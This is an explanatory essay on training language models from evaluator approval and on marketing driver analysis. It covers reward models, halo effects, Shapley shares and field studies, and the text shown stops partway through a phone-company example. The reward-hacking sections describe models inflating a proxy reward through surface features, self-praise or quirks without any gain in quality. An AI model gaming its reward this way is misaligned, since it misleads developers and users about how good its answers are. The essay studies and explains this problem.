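# Training AI models toward behaviours that win evaluator approval

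## Why a behaviour that wins may not be a behaviour that helps

Post-training is the stage in which developers shape a language model with feedback and rewards, after its initial training on large amounts of text. Much of the feedback comes from comparisons, in which an evaluator picks one of two answers to the same prompt. The evaluator may be a user, a paid rater or another language model. The evaluator's approval is the recorded verdict, such as a vote, rating, score or thumbs-up. Developers use approval as a proxy for quality, which includes correctness, completeness and usefulness. Approval is usually much easier to record than quality, so developers train on approval and hope that quality improves too.

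Analysts can now search thousands of these comparisons for winning behaviours, the features of answers associated with approval, such as headings, a confident tone or many citations. The obvious next step for a developer is to train the model to show more of them. This may improve the answers, or it may only make them suit the evaluator's taste without making them more useful. Marketing departments met the same problem earlier, when they ranked the "drivers" of customer satisfaction by their statistical association with an overall rating and then acted on the ranking. Some used relative-importance measures, which divide the credit among overlapping attributes.

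### From comparisons to a reward

Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, notes that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, a rater talked with a model, saw two candidate replies and marked a preference on an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. For training, the researchers used only which reply the rater preferred, not how strongly. Other comparisons come from chat applications that sometimes show a user two replies, or from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors vote between models. A program can also create comparisons without anyone's opinion, by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem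 with an incorrect one and labelling the correct one as the winner.

The result is preference data, a long list of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Lambert stresses that both answers in a pair may be wrong, and that the label records only which of the two was preferred.

The developer next fits a reward model to the data. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, a score for the whole answer. The standard recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired contests:

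P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that the evaluator prefers answer A to answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 higher than B's, and 88% when it is 2 higher.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to predict the recorded choices as well as possible, by lowering its average loss over the dataset. The loss for each pair is −ln P(chosen beats rejected), which is 0.13 if the reward model gave the winner an 88% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.1 if it gave 12%. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the predictions. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward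 score as an absolute measure of worth. The loss also doesn't depend on why the evaluator chose the winner.

With the reward model in place, the language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for this last step. Formally, training maximises the average of

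r(x, y) − β × KL

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point, and β is a weight that the developer sets. A large β keeps the model close to what it was. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model from the pairs themselves. The score that training pushes up is the proxy reward, as distinct from the quality it stands for.

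### What a diagnostic tool reports

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that searches preference data for features that predict which answer wins. The paper reports that in votes from Arena, answers with headings, lists and bold text win 19 percentage points more often, and answers that refuse the user's request win 31 points less often.

A figure like this comes from a logistic regression that predicts the winner of each pair from which answer shows more of the feature and how many more words one answer has than the other. The 19 points are the average difference in the first answer's predicted win rate between when it has more of the formatting and when the second answer does, at equal length. If nothing else favours either answer, the one with more formatting wins roughly 59.5% of the time and loses 40.5%.

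This number comes from a regression, not from an experiment that added or removed headings. The regression controlled for length but not quality, and Movva and colleagues had already filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. They note that they cannot be sure the features causally affect what people prefer, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal. A developer therefore cannot count on training to separate the causal features from the others.

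### Four explanations for the same association

Suppose headings win evaluator approval. At least four explanations fit, and they lead to different forecasts for an intervention, which means deliberately changing the use of headings rather than observing where they already occur.

In the best case, headings win approval because they make answers better. In a long repair guide, they help a reader find the right step, and the evaluator prefers the guide because it is easier to use. Adding headings to answers of that kind then raises both quality and approval, though adding one to a one-line reply doesn't help. Some winning behaviours are hard to explain any other way. For example, in another of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, direct, on-topic answers won 36 points more often.

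The evaluator may also like headings for their own sake, in which case adding more would raise approval without improving the answer. A preference that changes with the evaluator is one sign of taste. *Polyrating* (2024), which presents a statistical system for rating models, estimated the effect of several features separately for human and language-model evaluators. Readability raised a model's rating by 11 points with humans and lowered it by 4 with language models. Repetition lowered it by 4 points with humans and raised it by 9 with language models. An answer's quality doesn't depend on who reads it, so in each case at least one group was rewarding something other than quality. Length raised ratings with both groups, by 41 points with humans and 48 with language models, but this is weak evidence that they liked length for its own sake, since a longer answer may also be more complete.

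Headings may also be correlated with approval without causing it. Stronger models may format more heavily, or careful answers may happen to be the organised ones. If evaluators are voting for the care, adding headings to a careless answer would change neither its quality nor its approval. Movva and colleagues found a similar case in which the correlation was negative. In one dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts, so the annotators seem to have voted against irrelevance.

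A reward model has trouble distinguishing the features that make an answer good from those that merely accompany good answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) represents the problem as a graph in which factors that bear on the true reward and spurious factors, such as length or style, both have a path to the predicted reward. Ordinary fitting leaves both paths open. According to *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a learned reward that relies on the spurious path collapses once the old correlation disappears or reverses. The way developers gather data can make this worse, because often the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, so what people ask about is confounded with what they want from an answer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies this confounding and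 argues that predicting the effect of an intervention requires a reward model that relies on the true causal factors.

In the remaining case, the evaluator's overall verdict influences how they rate the behaviour. This is the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression to colour the ratings of single attributes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. The effect can distort any attribute that an evaluator rates by judgement, such as "well organised" or "confident", but not one that a program can count, such as the number of headings. An evaluator who already likes an answer rates its organisation higher too, so organisation appears to drive approval. Reorganising the answers would have only the effect that good organisation has by itself, which may be much smaller than it appears from the ratings.

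Halo is hard to prove because good work tends to be good in several respects at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 language-model judges that scored student essays on separate traits. The raw trait scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, which alone is not evidence of halo. After a statistical model removed the correlation it could explain, an average of 0.26 remained, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, the remaining correlation was 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, about the same as for the average language-model judge. Halo therefore affects both language-model judges and some trained human raters.

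### The headings example in numbers

Suppose a model puts headings on half of its answers. Of the answers with headings, 70% are good, compared with 40% of those without, so 55% of all its answers are good (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40%). An evaluator compares a random answer with headings to a random answer without them. The evaluator ignores headings, always prefers a good answer to a bad one, and flips a coin when both are good or both are bad.

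- The answer with headings is good and the other bad in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of comparisons.
- The answer with headings is bad and the other good in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%.
- The two tie in the remaining 46%: both are good in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% and both bad in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%.

The answer with headings wins all of the 42% and half of the 46%, for a total of 42% + 23% = 65%. It therefore has a 65–35 advantage even though the evaluator gives headings no weight.

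Now the developer adds headings to every answer and changes nothing else, so the share of good answers stays at 55%. When a random new answer is compared with a random old one, the new one is better in 0.55 × 0.45 = 24.75% of comparisons, worse in another 24.75%, and equally good in 50.5%. If a coin flip settles each tie, the new model wins 50% of the time.

Suppose the evaluator breaks ties between an answer with headings and one without by choosing the one with headings. In the original data, answers with headings now win all of these ties, so their win rate is 42% + 46% = 88%. After the change, the new model still wins 24.75% of comparisons outright. It also wins all of the 24.5% in which it ties with an old answer that lacks headings (0.5 × (0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.6)), and half of the 26% in which it ties with an old answer that has them. Its total win rate is 24.75% + 24.5% + 13% = 62.25%,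 with no gain in quality.

By contrast, if headings did cause the difference, adding them to the plain answers would raise the share of good ones from 40% to 70%.

| Effect of headings on quality | Evaluator on ties | Headings win, old data | Good answers afterwards | New model beats old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flips a coin | 65% | 55% | 50% |
| Raise it | Flips a coin | 65% | 70% | 57.5% |
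| None | Favours headings | 88% | 55% | 62% |
| Raise it | Favours headings | 88% | 70% | 69% |

An analyst with only the old votes cannot tell whether adding headings has no effect on helpfulness or raises it, because the 65% and the 88% are the same in both cases. Measuring again after training is of limited help if the measure is still approval. A developer whose answers did not improve, but whose evaluator favours headings, sees a 62% win rate, while a developer whose answers improved by 15 points sees 57.5% from a neutral evaluator.

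A reward model can reintroduce the problem even when the evaluator is neutral. Suppose the model can detect only headings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 65% win rate for answers with headings corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 in their favour. If half the answers already have headings, adding them to the other half raises the average proxy reward by 0.31 without improving quality. Real reward models detect much more than headings, which should reduce the error, but formatting can still be rewarded for any part of quality they miss.

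### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while quality stays the same or falls. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, describes it as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions and artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. The model doesn't need to intend this, because training makes high-scoring answers more probable, whatever earned the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that surface features are the most likely route, because a longer or more deferential answer is easier to produce than better reasoning.

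Formal definitions of reward hacking disagree about how bad the outcome has to be. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first one, under which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. Across all policies that may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward can't guide training.

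Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of a reasonable proxy on how people pick proxies in practice. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, meaning the behaviour before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speed goes with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, but when trained to maximise speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramp stood still. The true score, which penalises commute time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In their language-model test, they used a larger reward model as a stand-in for quality. Unrestrained training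 lowered its score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81, so optimising a proxy can help if the optimisation is limited enough.

Headings in the worked example meet only the first half of this definition. They correlate with quality in the old answers at about 0.30, but quality stays at 55% instead of falling. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a broader test that covers this case. They write a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, and count it as hacking when training raises the bias while the true reward falls or stays flat. A developer who paid for a training run that didn't improve the answers would probably prefer this broader test.

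Their experiments also covered behaviours that merely accompany good answers. They gave a small model a bonus for one chosen quirk at a time and recorded when the quirk took over. On an instruction-following task, a preference for certain words was slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones early in training (an odds ratio of 1.09), and it took hold at about step 116. Self-praise was more common in failed answers (0.53) and took until about step 478. There were few runs, but the order makes sense because while training is still rewarding good answers, it also rewards whatever tends to come with them.

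## How driver analysis ranks the attributes behind customer satisfaction

A company deciding what to improve often has only its customers' ratings, and the attributes it could improve tend to rise and fall together. Marketing researchers call the ranking of these attributes by their importance to customer satisfaction driver analysis.

### Asking customers or inferring from their ratings

In the standard survey, customers rate the company overall and then on separate attributes, usually 10 to 20 according to Sawtooth Software, which sells survey tools. For example, its *Driver Analysis* (2021) uses a survey in which 1,284 people rated their last visit to a casual restaurant overall and on ten attributes, such as taste, price and cleanliness.

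A company can measure stated importance by asking customers to rate the importance of each attribute, rank the attributes or divide 100 points among them. It can also infer importance by checking which attributes score high when the overall rating is high. This is derived importance, and driver analysis is the usual way to calculate it. A developer who analyses votes to find which behaviours win is measuring derived importance, while asking users what they want from a model would give stated importance.

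Stated and derived importance can disagree without either being wrong. Many airline passengers would say that safety matters most. But if nearly all of them give safety the same high score, it can't explain why some enjoyed their flight more than others, and its derived importance will be close to zero. Derived importance therefore depends on how much an attribute's ratings vary as well as how much customers care about it. Cucina, Walmsley and colleagues (2017) raise this objection to driver analysis of employee surveys in *Survey Key Driver Analysis*. Stated importance has a different weakness, since customers can easily call everything important.

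Cadwell, who writes a blog on marketing research, traces the idea of relative importance to experiments. In a conjoint study, researchers invent products, such as credit cards with various interest rates, fees and rewards, and ask people to rate them. The researchers vary the features independently, so there is only one way to divide the variation in the ratings among the features. The result still depends on the range of each feature. The interest rate will seem more important if the rates in the study differ by up to five percentage points instead of two. In an ordinary satisfaction survey, researchers don't vary the attributes, and the attributes overlap.

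### Correlation and regression

Guests at a hypothetical hotel rate their rooms' comfort and quietness and their overall satisfaction. Comfort has a correlation of 0.6 with satisfaction, quietness has a correlation of 0.5 with satisfaction, and comfort and quietness have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The analyst standardizes the ratings by rescaling each set to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

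The simplest measure of an attribute's importance is its correlation with satisfaction. The square of this correlation is the share of the variance in satisfaction that the attribute explains by itself, which is 36% for comfort and 25% for quietness. These shares add up to 61%, but the two attributes together explain only 36.1%, because comfort accounts for nearly everything that quietness explains. In the restaurant survey, the ten squared correlations add up to 188%.

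Regression takes the overlap into account by fitting

satisfaction = β₁ × comfort + β₂ × quietness + error

Each β is a standardized regression coefficient. If two guests give the same rating for quietness but differ by one standard deviation on comfort, β₁ is the predicted difference in their satisfaction, also in standard deviations. With two attributes, the coefficients are

β₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) = (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.36 = 0.556

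β₂ = (r₂ − r₁₂ × r₁) / (1 − r₁₂²) = (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / 0.36 = 0.056

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of comfort and quietness with satisfaction, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The explained variance, R², is β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ = 0.361. Comfort explains 0.360 by itself, so quietness adds only 0.001.

The coefficients are hard to estimate when predictors are correlated with each other, a problem known as collinearity. If the correlation between quietness and satisfaction were 0.47 instead of 0.50, the coefficient for quietness would be −0.028 instead of 0.056, which would suggest that guests prefer noise. In a survey of 1,000 guests, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 0.04, so the hotel could not distinguish 0.056 from zero. In the restaurant survey, only three of the ten coefficients were statistically significant, and the one for cleanliness was negative. Sawtooth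 Software concludes that such coefficients can't serve as measures of importance.

### Dividing up the overlap

Of the 0.361 of variance explained in the hotel example, comfort alone accounts for 0.111 (0.361 − 0.250), quietness alone for 0.001 (0.361 − 0.360), and the two share the remaining 0.249. In the restaurant survey, the ten attributes together explain 36% of the variance in satisfaction, but their unique contributions add up to only 8%. Relative-importance measures are rules for dividing the shared variance among the attributes.

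Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed the best-known rule in a 1980 textbook. The analyst enters the attributes into the regression one at a time, credits each with the rise in R² when it enters, repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. The hotel has only two orders:

- If comfort enters first, it gets 0.360 and quietness gets 0.001.
- If quietness enters first, it gets 0.250 and comfort gets 0.111.

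The average is 0.236 for comfort and 0.126 for quietness, which sum to the full 0.361, apart from rounding. Quietness therefore gets 35% of the importance, even though its coefficient is only 0.056. Nearly all of its share comes from the order in which it enters before comfort.

For p attributes, the share of attribute j is

share(j) = Σ [m! × (p − m − 1)! / p!] × [R²(M and j) − R²(M)]

The sum runs over every set M of the other attributes, including the empty set. R²(M) is the variance explained by a regression on the m attributes in M. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the attributes in M enter before j. Ten attributes can enter in about 3.6 million orders, but the analyst needs only 1,024 regressions, because R² doesn't depend on the order of entry.

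Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban describe in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) how researchers in several fields rediscovered the rule under new names. Kruskal called it averaging over orderings. In 1992 Stufken pointed out that it amounts to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible coalition. Lipovetsky and Conklin used the Shapley value explicitly in 2001, and marketing researchers often call the method Shapley value regression.

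Budescu's dominance analysis (1993) compares what two attributes add to the same sets of other attributes. Comfort is ahead of quietness in both possible comparisons, since it explains more alone (0.360 against 0.250) and adds more when the other is already in the regression (0.111 against 0.001). In many surveys, which attribute adds more depends on what is already in the regression. The analyst can then use general dominance, which averages what each attribute adds over all the sets. Chang and Chen (2025) point out in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* that general dominance is the same as the Shapley share.

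The number of regressions doubles with each extra attribute, so Johnson's relative weights (2000) offer a faster approximation. The first step replaces the attributes with uncorrelated stand-ins that are as close as possible to the originals. In matrix notation,

Z = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

where the columns of X are the attributes, scaled to unit length, and the columns of Z are the stand-ins. Since the stand-ins don't overlap, their squared correlations with satisfaction add up to R². The second step passes this credit back to the attributes:

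weight(j) = Σ λ²(j,k) × ρ²(k)

Here λ(j,k) is the correlation between attribute j and stand-in k, ρ(k) is the correlation between stand-in k and satisfaction, and the sum runs over all the stand-ins.

In the hotel example, each attribute has a correlation of 0.894 with its own stand-in and 0.447 with the other one, and the squares of these are 0.8 and 0.2. The squared correlations with satisfaction are 0.2722 for comfort's stand-in and 0.0889 for quietness's. Johnson's weights are therefore

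- comfort: 0.8 × 0.2722 + 0.2 × 0.0889 = 0.236
- quietness: 0.2 × 0.2722 + 0.8 × 0.0889 = 0.126

According to R-bloggers' *4 reasons to compute importance using Relative Weights rather than Shapley Regression*, Thomas and co-authors proved in 2014 that Relative Weights and Shapley Regression always give the same importance scores when there are two predictors. With more predictors the scores generally differ, but the correlation between the two sets is typically above 0.99.

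| Measure | Question | Comfort | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely does satisfaction follow this rating, ignoring the other? | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Standardized coefficient | How much does predicted satisfaction differ if only this rating differs? | 0.556 | 0.056 |
| Shapley share (general dominance) | How much explained variance does this rating add, averaged over all orders? | 0.236 | 0.126 |
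| Johnson's relative weight | How much explained variance comes back to this rating through the stand-ins? | 0.236 | 0.126 |

### What the shares look like in a real survey

Cadwell ran the calculations on an airline survey in which passengers rated 12 aspects of their last flight. Together the 12 ratings explained 59% of the variance in overall satisfaction. These are the results for seven of them:

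| Attribute | Correlation | Coefficient | Shapley share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 0.68 | 0.14 | 12.1% |
| Helpfulness | 0.68 | 0.13 | 12.1% |
| Friendliness | 0.66 | 0.15 | 11.6% |
| Seat comfort | 0.63 | 0.09 | 9.2% |
| Courtesy | 0.63 | 0.06 | 9.2% |
| Overhead storage | 0.56 | 0.02 | 6.3% |
| Flight options | 0.50 | 0.05 | 5.1% |

Overhead storage has the smallest coefficient of the 12 attributes, and that coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But its Shapley share is larger than that of flight options, whose coefficient is more than twice as big. The Shapley shares are averaged over millions of orderings and add up to 100%, but in this survey they rank the attributes in the same order as the plain correlations, apart from ties.

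The shares are also close together, ranging from 5.1% to 12.1%. If all 12 attributes were equally important, each would get 8.3%. Cadwell concludes that the ratings may be too correlated to show which attribute matters most, and that "relative importance is no solution to multicollinearity."

Percentages are also easy to misread when compared, because they are shares of variance, which is measured in squared units. In the restaurant survey, taste gets 27.9% and reasonable prices 9.1%, and Sawtooth Software describes taste as about three times as important. If the attributes didn't overlap, each share would be proportional to the square of the attribute's coefficient, so the effect of taste would be only about 1.75 times as large. When attributes overlap, even this conversion doesn't work.

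### The dispute over what the shares are good for

Defenders of these measures think they describe prediction fairly. When two attributes carry the same information, regression may give nearly all the credit to whichever predicts slightly better, and averaging over orderings avoids this. Averaging is also more stable. If the correlation between quietness and satisfaction fell from 0.50 to 0.47, the coefficient for quietness would change sign, but quietness's share of the credit would fall only from 35% to 31%. Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams (2002), in *Determining Predictor Importance in Multiple Regression Under Varied Correlational and Distributional Conditions*, tested eight measures in simulations and found that Budescu's and Johnson's identified the dominant predictor more often than the commonly used ones.

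Some defenders go much further. *Evaluating the Tonidandel & LeBreton Relative Weights Analysis Method* describes relative weights as a way to "show each variable's true impact." The hotel example contradicts this if "impact" means the result of a change. At least three explanations are compatible with its correlations, and they imply different results if the hotel improves one attribute by one standard deviation:

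| Why comfort and quietness go together | Gain in satisfaction from more comfort | Gain from more quietness |
|---|---|---|
| Newer rooms have more of both | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Quietness makes a room more comfortable | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Satisfied guests rate both attributes higher | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley split is 65% to 35% in all three cases. In the first, the hotel can soundproof an old room without making it more comfortable, so the gain in satisfaction is only the coefficient for quietness, 0.056. In the second, soundproofing also raises comfort by 0.8 standard deviations, so the gain is 0.8 × 0.556 + 0.056 = 0.50. In the third, satisfaction causes the ratings, and guests' rating habits account for the rest of their overlap, so improving either attribute does not raise satisfaction.

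The best argument for giving credit to an attribute with a small coefficient is that it may affect satisfaction only through another attribute and still be the cheaper or more practical one to change. Coleman (2022) makes this argument in *The Importance of Variable Importance* and therefore recommends the Shapley measure for choosing interventions, but would rely on it alone only when nothing is known about the causes.

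Coleman also discusses a rival measure, Feldman's PMVD, which weights some orderings more than others so that an attribute with a coefficient of zero gets no credit. With two attributes, it divides R² in proportion to what each adds when it enters last. In the hotel example, quietness adds 0.001 and the other attribute adds 0.111, so quietness gets 1% of the importance instead of 35%. Both measures produce shares that are never negative and add up to R², so these requirements can't settle which split is fair, and an analyst needs some idea of the causes to choose between them.

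The statistician Ulrike Grömping, who wrote widely used software for these measures, warns against using them without that knowledge. Coleman reports that she considers it better to know the full causal structure before intervening. She also says that an intervention can change how the attributes correlate, so its effect may be smaller than the old correlations suggest. For example, part of quietness's 35% came from the fact that quiet rooms also tended to be comfortable, and that correlation will weaken if the hotel soundproofs its old, uncomfortable rooms.

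In 2014, Thomas and co-authors raised a different objection, specific to Johnson's weights. They argued that the method is theoretically flawed in the step that regresses the original attributes on the stand-ins, and that researchers should stop using it despite its practical success. Chang and Chen answer that the weights are best understood as an approximation to general dominance. In their simulations, Johnson's way of constructing the stand-ins consistently approximated it more closely than the other common methods did. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but the weights still can't forecast a change any better than general dominance can.

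Cucina and colleagues doubt that driver analysis is worth doing. Using a large survey of employees at many organisations, they found that items picked at random predicted overall job satisfaction about as well as the ones the analysis chose. This is plausible if most items correlate about equally with the overall rating, as they do in the airline survey. Cucina and colleagues recommend that survey providers stop using the method until research supports it. Johnson (2017), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Conducting Key Driver Analyses*, replies that many of the problems are overstated or avoidable with competent analysis. But however competently the hotel calculates the shares, it cannot learn from them which of the three explanations is true.

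### When the overall impression comes first

The third explanation is the halo effect, in which guests who enjoyed their stay rate the room highly on everything. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, by Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann, reviewed the problem for the kinds of ratings used to study brand image, advertising and product positioning. Sawtooth Software considers halo an explanation for the overlap in its restaurant data, and quotes Thorndike's observation that it makes correlations "too high and too even."

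Sawtooth Software recommends relative-importance measures, which produce steadier percentages. But dividing R² more evenly can't show whether the attributes influenced satisfaction or satisfaction influenced the attribute ratings. If every rating mainly reflects one impression, the percentages divide that impression among the items on the questionnaire.

*Selective Halo Effects Arising From Improving the Interpersonal Skills of Frontline Employees* compared two medical clinics, one of which had trained its frontline staff in interpersonal skills. Patients at that clinic rated the staff higher, and they also gave higher ratings to aspects of the service unrelated to those employees. The spillover was limited to credence attributes, which customers find hard to judge. Halo would produce this pattern, although a study of two clinics can't rule out other differences between them. An analyst who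 saw only the ratings might credit the unrelated attributes for patients' satisfaction, even though the clinic hadn't changed them.

Halo can be useful information as well as an error to remove. Leuthesser, Kohli and Harich (1995), in *Brand equity*, used halo in ratings of three kinds of household products as an indicator of brand value, since a brand's owner would like to know how people feel about it in general. Cannon and Cipriani (2024), in *Quantifying halo effects in students' evaluation of teaching*, used an external measure of what the students were rating to separate out halo, and concluded that the evaluations could still be informative despite it. Most customer surveys have no such measure.

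A better questionnaire can help. *Halo in customer satisfaction measures* found less halo when customers believed the survey was meant to improve the service rather than judge it, and when they rated more attributes. Cadwell suggests asking about specific events that the airline controls and passengers can remember, rather than broad judgements such as "friendliness."

### Separating haloed answers from formed ones

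In *The Dimensionality of Customer Satisfaction Survey Responses and Implications for Driver Analysis*, Büschken, Otter and Allenby (2013) tried to separate the two kinds of answers statistically. Some respondents form an overall rating from their judgements of the attributes, as driver analysis assumes. Others start with an overall impression that influences how they rate the attributes. Büschken and colleagues argue that regression is appropriate only for the first group.

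In the group that rates from a single impression, ratings tend to rise and fall together, so it is easy to guess the rest from one. Statisticians call such ratings low-dimensional. The other group's separate judgements vary in more ways, because a passenger can like the crew and hate the seat. Büschken and colleagues built a Bayesian mixture model, which treats respondents as a blend of types and estimates which type fits each response. The model combines a regression from the attributes to satisfaction with a factor model in which a few underlying impressions produce all the ratings. It also accounts for differences in how people use the scale, since someone who gives everything an 8 or 9 out of habit could otherwise be mistaken for a case of halo.

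A numerical example shows why the separation matters. Suppose half of a hotel's guests base their satisfaction on comfort alone. In this half, comfort has a correlation of 0.8 with satisfaction, and quietness is uncorrelated with both. In the other half, halo produces correlations of 0.8 between all three ratings. If the two halves have the same averages and spread, the combined data has a correlation of 0.8 between comfort and satisfaction, and quietness has a correlation of 0.4 with each of them. Regression then gives comfort a coefficient of 0.76 and quietness 0.10. Quietness gets a Shapley share of 13%, although it doesn't affect any guest's satisfaction. Without the haloed half, the coefficients are 0.80 and 0, and the Shapley share of quietness is zero.

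Büschken and colleagues applied their model to surveys about hospitals, an academic programme, smartphones and theme parks. They compared the results with those of ordinary regression and concluded that meaningful estimates depend on correctly identifying the mix of responses. An earlier version of the work, *Do We Halo or Form?* (2011), reported that separating out the haloed responses in two customer satisfaction datasets improved the model's fit, produced stronger driver effects and led to inferences that the researchers considered more reasonable.

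A better fit and stronger effects are not evidence about an intervention, because the study compared two analyses of the same answers and did not check a forecast against what happened after a hospital changed something. Büschken and colleagues also mention that low-dimensional ratings can come from items that are not specific enough, rather than from halo, as when customers see little difference between "courtesy" and "friendliness." In that case, the company should rewrite the questions.

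Removing haloed answers may also make the ranking depend more on the people who know the product least. The Customer Institute's *The Halo Effect on Satisfaction Metrics* (2010), a blog summary of the work, reports that people who knew the product or service well were more likely to give haloed answers. A company that acts on the cleaned-up ranking would then be assuming that its most experienced customers want the same improvements as its less experienced ones.

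## What happened when firms acted on customer data

A company that has ranked its drivers will usually want to improve the ones near the top. The most direct way to test whether this works is to make the change for some customers and compare them with customers who didn't get it. Researchers have followed several companies that did this. In two countries, one company raised customers' ratings of the needs it targeted, but it clearly raised overall satisfaction in only one of them. Another, a phone company, recommended plans that should have saved customers money, and those who received the recommendations were more likely to leave than those who didn't.

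### KemTek improves five of 17 needs

Simester, Hauser and colleagues (2000), in *Implementing Quality Improvement Programs Designed to Enhance Customer Satisfaction*, studied a company they call KemTek. Customers rated KemTek on 17 needs (things they wanted from a supplier) and on overall satisfaction. KemTek then ran a programme to meet five of these needs better in some cities but not others, in both the United States and Spain. The researchers compared ratings from before and after the programme.

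The cities without the programme served as a control group, showing how much ratings would have changed anyway, for example because of a recession or a competitor's price cut. If ratings rose by 0.5 in the programme cities and 0.2 in the others, the estimated effect would be 0.3. This assumes that ratings in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. The assumption is safer when a lottery decides which customers get the change, but KemTek's study was a quasi-experiment and did not use one.

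A control group can't rule out halo, because customers who like the company better after the programme may give it higher marks on everything. To check for halo, Simester and colleagues used ratings of needs that the programme could not affect. Suppose KemTek had improved its deliveries but not its prices. If the ratings for both rose by 0.5, general goodwill would be the likely explanation. If only the rating for deliveries rose, customers had probably noticed better deliveries. The check can still miss some halo. In the study of two medical clinics, the spillover reached only the attributes that patients found hard to judge, so the rating of an easily judged need could stay the same while goodwill raised the rating of one that was harder to judge.

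An AI developer could use the same check after training a model to organise its answers better. The developer could ask evaluators to rate the accuracy of old and new answers that contain the same facts. If the accuracy ratings rose too, some of the rise in the other ratings would probably be due to the halo effect.

In Spain, scores on the targeted needs rose by 0.60 and overall satisfaction rose by 0.57. In the United States, scores on the targeted needs rose by 0.38, but the 0.15 rise in overall satisfaction was not statistically significant.

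As a rough calculation, suppose overall satisfaction is the average of the 17 needs and the 12 untargeted needs did not change. Raising the five targeted needs by 0.38, as in the United States, would then raise overall satisfaction by 5/17 × 0.38 = 0.11, close to the American result. Raising them by 0.60, as in Spain, would add 0.18, less than a third of the Spanish rise of 0.57. If the needs had unequal weights, the five targeted ones would have to carry 95% of the total weight to produce that rise.

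Simester and colleagues also found a rise in overall satisfaction in Spain that the 17 needs did not explain. Perhaps the programme improved something that the survey didn't ask about, or customers liked seeing the company make an effort, and this goodwill raised their overall rating more than their ratings of individual needs. The difference matters to KemTek because a better service may keep customers satisfied for longer than a pleasant surprise.

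The ratings were too highly correlated for the researchers to estimate how much weight each need deserved, so KemTek could not learn which of its five improvements had been worth the money, or whether five other needs would have been a better choice.

Simester and colleagues interpret the results as largely favourable to the programme. This is reasonable for the targeted needs, since their ratings rose in both countries. The evidence on overall satisfaction comes mostly from Spain. The American figure is consistent with no effect, but also with the modest effect one might expect from improving five of 17 needs.

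### A phone company recommends better plans

Satisfaction ratings matter to a company partly because satisfied customers are expected to stay. Companies call the loss of customers churn and have studied its causes closely. The review *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that a 1% increase in a firm's retention rate raises the long-term value of its customers by nearly 5%.

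Several studies have found that phone customers who regularly use more than their plan includes are more likely to leave. Recommending a plan that suits them better should save them money and give them less reason to go. Verizon, Vodafone and AT&T all offered such recommendations.

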